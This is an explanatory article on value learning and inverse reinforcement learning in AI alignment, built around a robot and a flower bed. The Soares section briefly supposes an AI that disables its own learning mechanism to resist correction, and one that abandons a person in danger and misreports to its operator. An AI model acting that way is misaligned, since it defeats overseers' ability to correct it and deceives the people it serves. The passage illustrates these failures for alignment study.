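# Value learning in AI alignment, and how it differs from learning ethics from examples of right behaviour

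## What a machine can learn from human data: actions, verdicts, goals and values

In value learning, a machine infers from human data what people want or care about, and then acts on what it has inferred. The data may be records of what people did, their answers to questions, or their ratings of a machine's work. Value learning is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend and act in keeping with human values. Researchers turned to data because nobody has produced a formula that covers everything people would object to, and a machine that optimizes hard for an incomplete formula tends to cause harm in ways the formula doesn't cover.

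Another family of methods also learns from people but treats ethics as a set of examples. The machine copies good conduct, or learns to give the verdicts people gave on moral cases ("wrong", "acceptable"), without first inferring the goals or values behind them. The two families share much of their data, and writers often conflate them. But the machine learns different things from each, and the difference matters most in situations the data did not cover and for machines more capable than the people who taught them.

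### Three robots and a flower bed

A person walks home every evening, and a flower bed lies across the direct route. Walking through it takes 2 minutes and walking round it takes 6. The person goes round on 9 trips in 10. A household robot has to make the same trip with the shopping, and its builders give it a record of the person's walks to learn from.

Each recorded walk is a demonstration, an example of someone acting that is stored as pairs of situations and actions. The robot needs at least a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A policy doesn't include reasons for the actions. "At the bed, go round with probability 0.9" is a policy, and so is "always cross".

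A reward function, by contrast, scores states, actions or outcomes. One for this garden might subtract a point for each minute of walking and ten points for trampled flowers. A function that scores a whole course of events is usually called a utility function. Because a reward function doesn't choose actions, the robot also needs a way to find actions that score well. A planner uses a model of the world to predict where each course of action would lead, and picks the one with the best score. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives the score as a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In this example, crossing loses 12 points and going round loses 6, so a planner sends the robot round.

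The garden example could lead to three different robots. The first copies the route. Its builders train a policy to match the recorded walks, and if the copy is faithful, the robot goes round the flowers nine times in ten and tramples them on the tenth. The second learns the verdict that crossing is wrong. The recorded walks are not enough for this, because someone has to mark the crossings "wrong". The builders then have to make the verdict affect the robot's movements, perhaps by vetoing any route it classes as wrong. The third infers that the person cares about the flowers, and roughly how much they count against four extra minutes, and then plans its own route. Unlike the builders of the first robot, its builders have to decide how to interpret the tenth walk, which may have been a slip or a real preference on a rainy night.

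On most evenings all three robots go round the bed, so an observer could not tell them apart. The robot that infers values has learned a score for outcomes, and it searches for plans that score well. The other two have learned a mapping, one from situations to actions and the other from situations to verdicts, and they reproduce it. The difference may become visible once somebody moves the bed or lays a plank over it.

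A technical objection to this distinction is that any policy can be rewritten as the maximisation of a utility function, one that scores 1 for every history in which the robot did what the policy dictates and 0 for every other history. In that sense the copying robot maximises something too. But this function holds no information beyond the policy. It contains nothing about flowers, and a planner that used it would only find the old behaviour again. A score adds something to the policy when it ranks outcomes that the demonstrator never reached.

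### A machine that is unsure what to value

Dewey (2011) gave an early formal definition of value learning in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey objected to using reinforcement learning for very intelligent machines because a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise its expected reward, whatever its designers meant the reward to stand for, and people do not share that goal. A value learner, in Dewey's sense, can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided that its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function.

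In simplified notation, the machine picks the action

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{h}P(h\mid \text{past},a)\;\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here *h* is a possible complete history of what the machine does and observes, both so far and in the future. The first probability is the chance that this history comes about if the machine takes action *a*. Each *U* is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that it is the right one, given all the evidence in that history. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule with a drone that has a sandwich to deliver and can fly to either the customer's workplace or their home.

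In the flower bed example, suppose the robot has two candidate reward functions. The first counts only minutes, and the second also subtracts 10 points for trampling flowers. Let *p* be the probability that the second is correct. Going round the bed scores −6 under both. Crossing it scores −2 under the first and −12 under the second, so its expected score is −2 − 10*p*. The robot should therefore go round whenever *p* is above 0.4, even if it isn't sure that the flowers matter.

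Now the robot can also ask the person, which takes one minute. With *p* at 0.5, crossing is worth −7 and going round −6. If the robot asks, half the time it learns that only minutes count and crosses for −2, and half the time it learns that the flowers matter and goes round for −6. The average is −4, or −5 after subtracting the minute spent asking, which is better than either alternative. The gain comes from the term P(U | h). The rule evaluates each future using the probabilities that would hold *in that future*, after the person has answered, so taking time to find out what to value can be worthwhile.

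The formula is a definition that can't be used as a procedure, because no real machine can look through every possible history. It also leaves P(U | h) unspecified, so somebody has to decide how a walk round a flower bed bears on what the walker cares about. Dewey's proviso about evidence covers this decision, and making it is most of the difficulty of value learning.

### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

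Dewey's agent learns a utility function and also maximises it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why a system that learns a utility function will not necessarily maximise it. The problem in the title is how to build an intelligent machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. Soares imagines a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, that is given the task of curing cancer. Its operators would not want it to steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on, but the goal of curing cancer does not rule out either.

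Soares argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine might understand what its designers meant, but that this understanding alone would not make it act as they intended. People know that sex evolved to be pleasurable because it led to reproduction, yet they do not conclude from this that contraceptives are abhorrent.

The analogy is rough, and Soares warns against treating natural selection as a person, but the point about design is firmer. In a planner, the part that predicts the world is separate from the part that scores outcomes, and knowledge of what the owner wants belongs to the predicting part. A robot could predict exactly how upset the person will be about the tulips and cross anyway, because its score counts only the minutes taken. So a system that answers questions about human values correctly, even expertly, is not a value learner until someone connects what it knows to what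 it pursues.

The simplest connection Soares considers is modelled on image recognition. Engineers can train a system to recognise cats from labelled pictures, even though nobody can write down a formal test for a cat in a video. *Inductive value learning* would similarly use labelled data to teach a system how to rate outcomes. The system would build a causal model of its surroundings, predict the outcome of each available action, rate those outcomes and take the action that leads to the best one. The training data would change the ratings.

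A value learner can train on labelled examples, just as a learner of moral verdicts does, but the two differ in what the labels describe. Marking "crossing the flower bed" as wrong labels an act, while marking "flowers flattened, shopping home in 2 minutes" as bad labels an outcome. A planner can apply the outcome's rating to any route it comes up with, including routes nobody has walked.

Labelling outcomes raises its own problems. One is how to represent an outcome, which has no obvious basic unit like the pixels of a picture. Soares gives the example of programmers who want a system to produce diamond, and who label each training outcome by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. If the system later improves its physics and adopts a model whose basic items are protons, neutrons and electrons rather than atoms, it may find no carbon anywhere and become indifferent between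 all the outcomes it rates as likely. Soares calls the difficulty of finding what a label refers to inside a changing model the ontology identification problem. He suggested research directions but no solution.

Gaps in the labels cause a different failure. Suppose a training set rates happy people high and suffering people low, but omits animatronic puppets that imitate happiness. A system trained on it could end up mass-producing the puppets. If the system predicted that further training data would lower their rating, it might remove its own learning mechanism first, since nothing in "take the best-rated action" protects that mechanism. Dewey's rule avoids this particular problem because it evaluates each future by the evidence that future would contain, not by today's ratings.

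Soares also sketches a more elaborate design, nicknamed "do what I mean", in which the system models its operator, extracts the operator's preferences from the model, and sets its ratings to match. He counts inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would make sense of someone's observed behaviour, as a version of this. He cautions that people's preferences are about the world, so a score that covers only observations will miss some of what matters to them. Suppose the operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer. The betrayal may score higher on what the operator sees, even though what happened is plainly worse.

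### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, published on the website Arbital, distinguishes two kinds of value learner. An ambitious value learner infers someone's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing that person's goals after their death, and from month to month it might do things the person would never have thought of doing. A narrow value learner infers the subgoals someone is pursuing at present, such as fixing a bug without introducing new ones, or getting an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. A narrow learner would learn to bring the shopping home without damaging the tulips, while an ambitious one would need to infer how much weight the person gives, on reflection, to plants, neighbours and people not yet born.

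Christiano doubts that there is a single fact about "what I want" in many of the ambitious cases. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions about how to balance their own welfare against that of others, and the machine would have to extend those answers to population ethics and to technologies that do not exist yet. He thinks it is unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power. The objection to the narrow version is that it looks inadequate, because sufficiently clever machines will be able to make much better long-term plans than we can, and people will want to use them.

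Christiano replies that narrow learning can do more than it seems to. People's ordinary subgoals include staying in control of their machines, acquiring resources and better understanding what they want, and a machine could pursue these as cleverly as it can without settling any deep question of ethics. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors and leave the major conclusions to them. This is plausible, but it depends on the machine having learned a robust notion of "control", and Christiano concedes that the link between narrow learning and the control of superintelligent systems is poorly understood.

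Usage varies between sources. The essay sequence *Value Learning* describes ambitious value learning as an attempt to give an AI the correct utility function and so avoid catastrophe, which is close to Christiano's meaning. Some alignment researchers, however, define narrow value learning as any method that yields the wanted behaviour in a limited domain, whether or not the machine represents a preference. That definition includes plain imitation, so the robot that copies the route counts as a value learner, though it would not under Dewey's or Soares's definition because it has no utility function or ratings to learn.

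### Which target, and who picks it

Even a machine that looks for something behind the behaviour could infer any of several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical paper from the AI company DeepMind, Gabriel (2020) observes that "value" is a placeholder in this field and distinguishes six targets.

| Target | What the machine does, in Gabriel's scheme | Applied to the flower bed |
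|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Told to get home as fast as possible, it goes through the tulips |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | Given the same words, it goes round, because the person took the flowers for granted |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | It goes round, because the person mostly does |
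| Informed (ideal) preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | It crosses once the gardener has cleared the bed, though the person has not heard |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | It hurries if the shopping includes medicine they need |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | It spares a neighbour's flowers even if the person does not care about them |

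The record of walks is most directly evidence of revealed preferences, and Gabriel has several objections to aligning a machine with those. People choose things that harm them, through addiction or ignorance. Some want others to suffer. People who have had little may learn to want little, so a machine that followed their choices would help to keep them where they are. Behaviour also reveals preferences only about choices that people actually face, which leaves out emergencies. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that combine a person's direction with outside constraints, and thinks the hard part is finding a fair way to choose principles when people disagree.

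Some researchers had hoped that learning from examples would spare them from having to take moral positions. A machine might imitate a moral expert, for instance, or extract values from a large body of behaviour. Gabriel answers that choosing the data still requires a moral judgement, because somebody has to decide who the expert is or whose behaviour to include. What people do and believe doesn't settle what is right, since they may be mistaken. This argument applies equally to copying and to inference. In the garden example, somebody chose to record this walker and not the neighbour who tramples the bed every night, and that was a moral judgement made before any robot learned anything.

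### Top-down and bottom-up

An older vocabulary comes from machine ethics, which *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) described as an emerging field that seeks to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Its example was a driverless train that has information about five workers on one track and a child on the other, and will act in some way regardless of its engineers' views on the dilemma. Allen, Wallach and Smit set aside whether a machine can really be moral, and aimed at machines that act "as if" they were moral agents.

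The same three writers had already sorted the methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid in the subtitle of an earlier paper, *Artificial Morality* (2005). According to a review of Wallach and Allen's later book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, top-down approaches program an ethical theory directly into the robot, while bottom-up approaches rely on artificial evolution or machine learning. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places the methods on a continuum. The top-down end includes logical rules and written specifications, such as a plain-language instruction telling a language model to protect people's privacy. The bottom-up end includes inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its output.

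The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" describe whether somebody wrote the moral principles down beforehand, which is a separate question from whether a machine learns values or right behaviour. Copying the walker's route and inferring that the walker cares about flowers are both bottom-up, because in neither case did anyone state a principle. Top-down methods can likewise specify either acts or outcomes. "Never cross a flower bed" is a rule about acts, and a robot can only comply with it or break it. "Minus ten points for trampled flowers" scores an outcome, and a planner will search for routes that score well. Tennant and colleagues favour hybrids much like the second, in which people write a reward from an explicit moral principle and the machine learns by trial and error how to earn it.

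## Inferring a person's goals from what they do

To infer what the walker cares about, a robot must derive a reward function from recorded walks. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses the usual problem of finding behaviour that earns a given reward. Course slides from McGill (2024) trace the idea to control theory, where Kalman posed a version of the problem in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input.

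The method is attractive because people can often do a task well without being able to write down what they are optimising. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of riding a bicycle, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could give each of these the right weight. Repeating a driver's exact movements would not work either, because traffic differs on every trip.

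### From recorded walks to a policy

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm usually takes as input a set of demonstrations and a model of the environment. The model lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Researchers write it as a Markov decision process with the reward left out. In the garden example, the model has to include that crossing the bed flattens the flowers, because otherwise the algorithm couldn't connect the person's detour with the tulips.

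The builders also choose features, which are the things a reward might depend on, such as minutes spent walking or flowers trampled. The reward is typically a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights.

The designer then makes an assumption about how the person's choices depend on the reward. Given that assumption, the algorithm searches for weights that make the recorded choices the best ones available, or at least probable ones. Many algorithms guess some weights, compute how a person with those weights would behave, compare the result with the demonstrations, adjust the guess, and repeat until the weights barely change. A planner then uses the finished reward to compute a policy for the robot to follow.

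Nobody can observe a reward directly, so a lot depends on the assumption about choice.

### A person who never slips

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the demonstrated policy is optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so. To keep the notation short, relabel the actions so that the person takes action *a*₁ in every state. Let *P*ₐ be the table of probabilities of moving between states under action *a*, let *R* be the list of rewards for the states, and let γ be a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A person who carries on as demonstrated can expect a total reward of

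$$V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$$

from each state. The demonstrated action is optimal when no other action leads, on average, to states with a higher *V*. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from the standard definition of an optimal policy. Substituting for *V* gives the condition on the reward:

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\succeq\;0\quad\text{for every other action }a$$

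The symbol ⪰ means that the inequality has to hold in every state.

In the garden, suppose a person loses 0.5 points for each minute of walking and *w* points for trampling the flowers. Going round takes 6 minutes and loses 3 points. Crossing takes 2 minutes and loses 1 + *w*. Always going round is therefore optimal for any *w* ≥ 2. It is also optimal if every reward is zero, since all behaviour then scores the same. To choose among the rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal, Ng and Russell favoured those under which the demonstrated action beats the next best by a wide margin, penalised large rewards, and used linear programming to make the choice.

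But the walker in the garden crosses the bed on one evening in ten. If that behaviour is optimal, both routes must be equally good, so *w* must be exactly 2. A person with *w* = 2 has no reason to prefer either route, so the reward doesn't explain why the split is nine to one.

### Doing as well as the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng relaxed the assumption that the expert succeeds in maximising a reward, and assumed only that the expert tries to. They also no longer required the algorithm to find the true reward, and aimed instead for a policy that performs as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward.

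They did this with *feature expectations*, the discounted totals of each feature that a policy can expect to accumulate:

$$\mu(\pi)=E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\right]$$

Here φ(*s*) is the list of features in state *s*. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ, the value of a policy π is θ · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value whatever the weights are.

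1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy collected so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy in the collection scores no more than ε below the expert under the expert's true weights. A designer can inspect the collection and pick a policy. Alternatively, the robot can draw one at random before each run, with probabilities chosen so that its average features come close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends, after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also bounded the number of demonstrations needed. With *k* features, it is enough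 to have

$$m\;\geq\;\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^{2}}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. If the true reward depends partly on something the features leave out, the robot's performance falls in proportion to the size of the omission.

In the garden, the person averages 5.6 minutes and 0.1 tramplings a trip. A robot that goes round with probability 0.9 matches both averages, so it does as well as the person whatever the penalty for trampling a flower bed. It also repeats the person's slips, much as a copying robot would. If the true penalty for trampling is 4 points, this robot loses an average of 3.2 points a trip, while one that always went round would lose 3. The guarantee is only that the robot will do as well as the demonstrator, and a designer who wants it to do better has to know which of the collected policies is better.

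### Letting the person make mistakes

To treat the tenth walk as a possible slip, the algorithm needs a model of slips. The usual choice is the noisy-rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If option *i* has value *U*ᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\,bU_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,bU_j}}$$

The number *b* measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At *b* = 0 the choice is random, and when *b* is large the person almost always picks the best option. Under this model, people make small mistakes more often than serious ones.

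Going round the bed is worth −3 and crossing it is worth −(1 + *w*), so the odds of going round are *e* to the power *b*(*w* − 2). The person goes round nine times for each crossing, which gives

$$b(w-2)=\ln 9\approx 2.2$$

If *b* is 1, then *w* is about 4.2, and the person would walk for more than 8 minutes to spare the flowers. If *b* is 0.5, then *w* is about 6.4, and the person would walk for nearly 13 minutes. A less reliable person has to care more about the flowers to produce the same record. The record alone doesn't determine *b*, so the builders have to supply a value for it or find other evidence of it.

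Both estimates are well above 2, so a planner would send the robot round every evening. Unlike the robot that matches averages, this one treats the crossing as a mistake and does not repeat it. The estimates would lead to different behaviour if roadworks stretched the detour to 12 minutes. The robot would then lose 6 points by going round, and by crossing it would lose 5.2 on one estimate and 7.4 on the other, so whether it walked through the tulips would depend on the choice of *b*.

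Ramachandran and Amir used noisy choice in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which they introduced in 2007. Their method returns a probability for each candidate reward instead of a single best guess:

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\,bQ_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\,bQ_R(s,a')}}$$

*D* is the set of demonstrations, and *P*(*R*) is the probability assigned to the reward *R* before seeing the demonstrations. *Q* is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on.

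Suppose *w* could be 1, 4 or 10, all equally likely at first, and *b* is 1. After nine walks round the bed and no crossings, the probability is 76% for *w* = 10, 24% for *w* = 4 and almost zero for *w* = 1. On the tenth evening the person crosses. Somebody with *w* = 10 would do that about once in 3,000 trips, and somebody with *w* = 4 about once in eight, so the probability of *w* = 4 jumps to 99%. This one lapse shifts the probabilities more than several ordinary evenings would have. The calculation also gives a version of the term that Dewey's rule left unspecified, the probability that a candidate utility function is right given the evidence.

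### Whole routes, and 25 taxi drivers

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a gap in Abbeel and Ng's method. When the demonstrator is imperfect, many different mixtures of behaviour match the same feature totals, and nothing in the method selects one. Ziebart and colleagues chose the probability distribution over paths that matches the totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible, so that it includes no preference the data did not require. Entropy is the measure of spread, and for environments without chance events the answer is

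$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\,\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where ζ is a path, *f* is its feature totals and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisy-rational formula applied to complete paths. There is no separate *b*, because larger weights have the same effect as greater reliability.

The path formula can give different probabilities from a model that treats each action separately, as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third. A model of separate actions splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the two routes that share a road get a quarter each and the third gets half. The same model gives different probabilities for the return trip. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the best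 policy might not be the most probable one under such a model.

The algorithm fits the weights by comparing feature totals in the demonstrations with the totals predicted from the current weights. If real drivers cover more motorway miles than predicted, it raises the weight on motorway miles. Listing all possible paths would take far too long, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to calculate how often a driver would use each road.

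Ziebart and colleagues tested it on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Their road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, circular or noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest. They then gave each model the start and destination of the other 7,403 trips and had it predict the routes.

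| Model | Average share of route distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice of each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over the fastest route shows that the taxi drivers' choices contain information about more than speed. The gap between the two noisy-choice models is much smaller, although Ziebart and colleagues report it is statistically significant. The test measured prediction but did not check, by asking the drivers or otherwise, whether the weights describe what they care about.

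For environments where actions have uncertain results, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that works when chance has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart later developed maximum causal entropy, a version designed for uncertain outcomes. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe it as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

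### Learning values by name

The taxi model has one set of weights for all 25 drivers and applies them to physical quantities such as miles of motorway. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) set out to learn a separate set of weights for each person, applied to values people would recognise by name, such as comfort or sustainability.

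They split the problem in two. *Value grounding learning* finds what each value means in a particular domain, in the form of a reward function that scores how well an action serves that value. *Value system identification* then finds how heavily each agent, here a simulated person, weighs the values against one another. The agents share the meanings and differ only in the weights, so agent *j* has the reward

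$$R_j(s,a)=\sum_i w_{j,i}\,R_{v_i}(s,a)$$

where *v*ᵢ is a named value and *w* is the weight that agent *j* gives it. Their running example has two car routes. A congested route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who weighs efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability gives the city route −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. This driver takes the motorway even though efficiency matters more to them and the city route is the more efficient one.

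The meaning of each value comes from comparisons, in which an expert judges how much better one course of action serves that value than another. Demonstrations would be a poor source, because somebody who always chooses option A over B and C reveals nothing about whether B is better than C. The comparisons have to include the size of the difference because the weights will later be used to trade a loss on one value against a gain on another. The algorithm then learns the weight each agent gives each value from the agent's behaviour, using a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

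Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this in two simulations. One has 1,200 states and puts a firefighter in a burning high-rise, acting on *professionalism* (good firefighting practice) and *proximity* (saving lives at all costs). Evacuating occupants gets the full score of 1 for proximity if there is someone to evacuate and the attempt does not incapacitate the firefighter, but its score for professionalism drops by 0.2 with each step up in the fire's intensity. Stopping to assess the building when the firefighter knows little about its state scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. The other simulation uses 714 road segments in Shanghai. Its drivers care about sustainability (low fuel use), efficiency (short travel time) and comfort, which falls as speed rises.

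The algorithm trained on 10,000 comparisons per value in the fire simulation and 7,000 per value in the road simulation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then combined the learned meanings using various weights and checked whether the combinations ranked new pairs of trajectories as the true meanings would. The rankings matched in at least 98.7% of cases for the fire and 100% for the roads. Roads were easier because each road value depends directly on one feature, whereas the firefighting scores follow rules that change with the situation.

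In the second stage, the algorithm recovered the weights of all six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002. These agents ranged from caring only about proximity to caring only about professionalism. On the roads, the learned policies reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, but some of the estimated weights were wrong. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, while the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Driving on fast roads in this network also tends to use less fuel, so different weights on fuel and time can lead to the same routes. The estimated weights still predicted 95% of that driver's preferences between randomly chosen trajectories.

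These conditions are favourable because the simulated agents really did choose by a weighted sum of the values, the comparisons contained no errors, and in the second stage the algorithm worked from the agents' actual policies instead of a limited sample of their behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results would apply to real data.

A single unlabelled reward could have produced the same driving, but separate values let people read the weights, compare two people's weights, or adjust them for a new user without relearning what comfort means. With one unlabelled score, an engineer can see that a driver prefers a certain road but not whether fuel or time is the reason. However, learning separate values requires people to list the relevant ones beforehand and supply comparisons for each one. The labels can also mislead. Anyone reading the estimates for the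 driver above would conclude that the driver cares somewhat about sustainability, which is false.

### The values of a whole society

The next step was to learn the values of many people at once. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) keep one shared meaning for each value but sort the agents into clusters, each with its own set of weights. The clusters should represent their members well and differ clearly from one another. Without the second requirement, the simplest solution would be a cluster for every agent.

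Their algorithm alternates between assigning each agent to the cluster whose weights best predict that agent's preferences and adjusting the weights and the meanings to fit the agents better. At the same time, it learns how to act for each cluster, and it periodically queries a random group of agents about new behaviour it has just tried. The agents say which of two trajectories they prefer overall and which better serves each value, but they no longer have to say by how much.

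In a smaller version of the fire simulation, 15 agents held five different sets of weights. The algorithm found four clusters in eight runs out of ten and five in the other two, and the clusters correctly predicted 96.8% of the agents' preferences on average. An existing algorithm, adapted for the comparison, predicted 92.2%. In the other simulation, 28 agents drove a car through a grid of streets, with 14 different sets of weights on reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The new algorithm predicted 90.8% of their preferences, and the existing one 89.0%. An earlier method by the same researchers, which makes no new queries during training, predicted 77.1%.

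The results varied noticeably between runs, and some clusters with different weights ended up with identical policies. In the fire simulation, most clusters had policies that were close to efficient, but fewer than half had a strictly efficient one, meaning that no other policy could serve one value better without serving the other worse. In the car simulation, the learned meaning of comfort agreed with the agents' own judgements only 74.8% of the time. All the simulated agents meant the same thing by comfort, so the mismatches in the remaining quarter of cases were errors in learning. In a real society, disagreement about meanings would add to these mismatches.

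## What behaviour leaves undecided about values

In the Shanghai simulation, more records of the same driver on the same roads would not have corrected the algorithm's mistaken estimate of that driver's values. Researchers call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that no amount of such data could single out one answer.

The simulated drivers were also easier to study than real people, because they always chose well by their own standards and nobody had to ask whether their values were right.

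### Many rewards for the same walk

Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins can exclude the all-zero reward, but other rivals to the true reward are harder to get rid of. Many of them come from *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, with 0 for states that end the task. Then change the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′:

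$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trip the additions cancel, except for the potential of the starting point, which every route shares.

Suppose the middle of the flower bed has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0. Ignoring discounting, the robot gains 5 extra points for stepping into the bed and loses 5 for stepping out, so the total reward for crossing doesn't change. Someone reading this reward might think the walker loves standing in the flower bed, but a planner using it would still send the robot around.

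Shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so it does no harm if the robot only has to act. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards are consistent with several kinds of data, and when the remaining ambiguity matters.

| What the learner observes | What stays open, even with unlimited data |
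|---|---|
| The policy of someone who always acts optimally | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state |
| The policy of a noisily rational person whose reliability *b* is known | Potential shaping, and how the reward for an action divides among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour, with *b* known | Only the rewards for steps that cannot happen |
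| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the reward, and the rewards for steps that cannot happen |

Surprisingly, comparisons that contain errors leave less undecided about values than comparisons without them. People err more often when two options are close in value, so the error rate helps us estimate the size of the gap. A walker who always goes round the bed shows only that the penalty for trampling is at least 2 points, but if the walker crosses it one time in ten and *b* is known, we can calculate the penalty exactly. This extra information is reliable only to the extent that people err in the way the formula describes.

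When a robot plans in the same environment it learned in, most of the ambiguity is harmless, because every reward function that fits the data leads to the same optimal behaviour. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they give only a ranking of outcomes, which doesn't determine how to choose between gambles.

Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one setting can produce different behaviour in another. Suppose that crossing the bed flattens the flowers on four trips in five. The person's reward subtracts 5 points for flattened flowers and nothing for spared ones, an average loss of 4 points a crossing. An absurd rival reward subtracts nothing for flattened flowers and 20 points for spared ones. Its average loss is also 4, so the robot takes the same walks under either reward. After heavy rain, every crossing flattens the flowers. The robot still goes round the bed under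 the person's reward, but under the rival it walks straight through.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, a rival reward that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any average reward. The proof relies on letting rewards depend on where an action leads. If they depend only on the state and the action, this ambiguity disappears, but the ambiguity from shaping remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that noisily rational behaviour fixes such rewards only up to shaping, however rich the data, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

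This leftover freedom affects whether the robot learns about acts or about outcomes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that explain a noisily rational policy π. With *b* set to 1 and the time index left out, it reads

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+\nu(s)-\gamma\,E[\nu(s')]$$

where ν gives each state a value, and almost any choice of ν will do. In the garden, log 0.9 − log 0.1 is 2.2. Ignoring discounting, the reward for the act of going round therefore exceeds the reward for crossing by 2.2, minus the difference in value between an intact bed and a flattened one. If that difference is 4.2, crossing comes out as the better act by 2 points, which is exactly what the four minutes saved are worth. All of the walker's reluctance then concerns the ruined bed left behind. If the difference is zero, the walker dislikes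 the act of crossing itself.

The recorded walks fit both accounts. But suppose the neighbour's dog is about to run through the flowers. A robot that learned a score for the condition of the bed will shut the gate, but one that learned only a penalty for crossing it has no reason to.

### Watching the same person somewhere else

A second environment can rule out many of the rival rewards. If a plank covers the bed, crossing always spares the flowers. Someone with the absurd reward would still lose 20 points by crossing on the plank and would keep going round, so a walker who uses the plank does not have that reward. A walker who runs to shut the gate on the dog cares about the bed itself, not only about crossing it.

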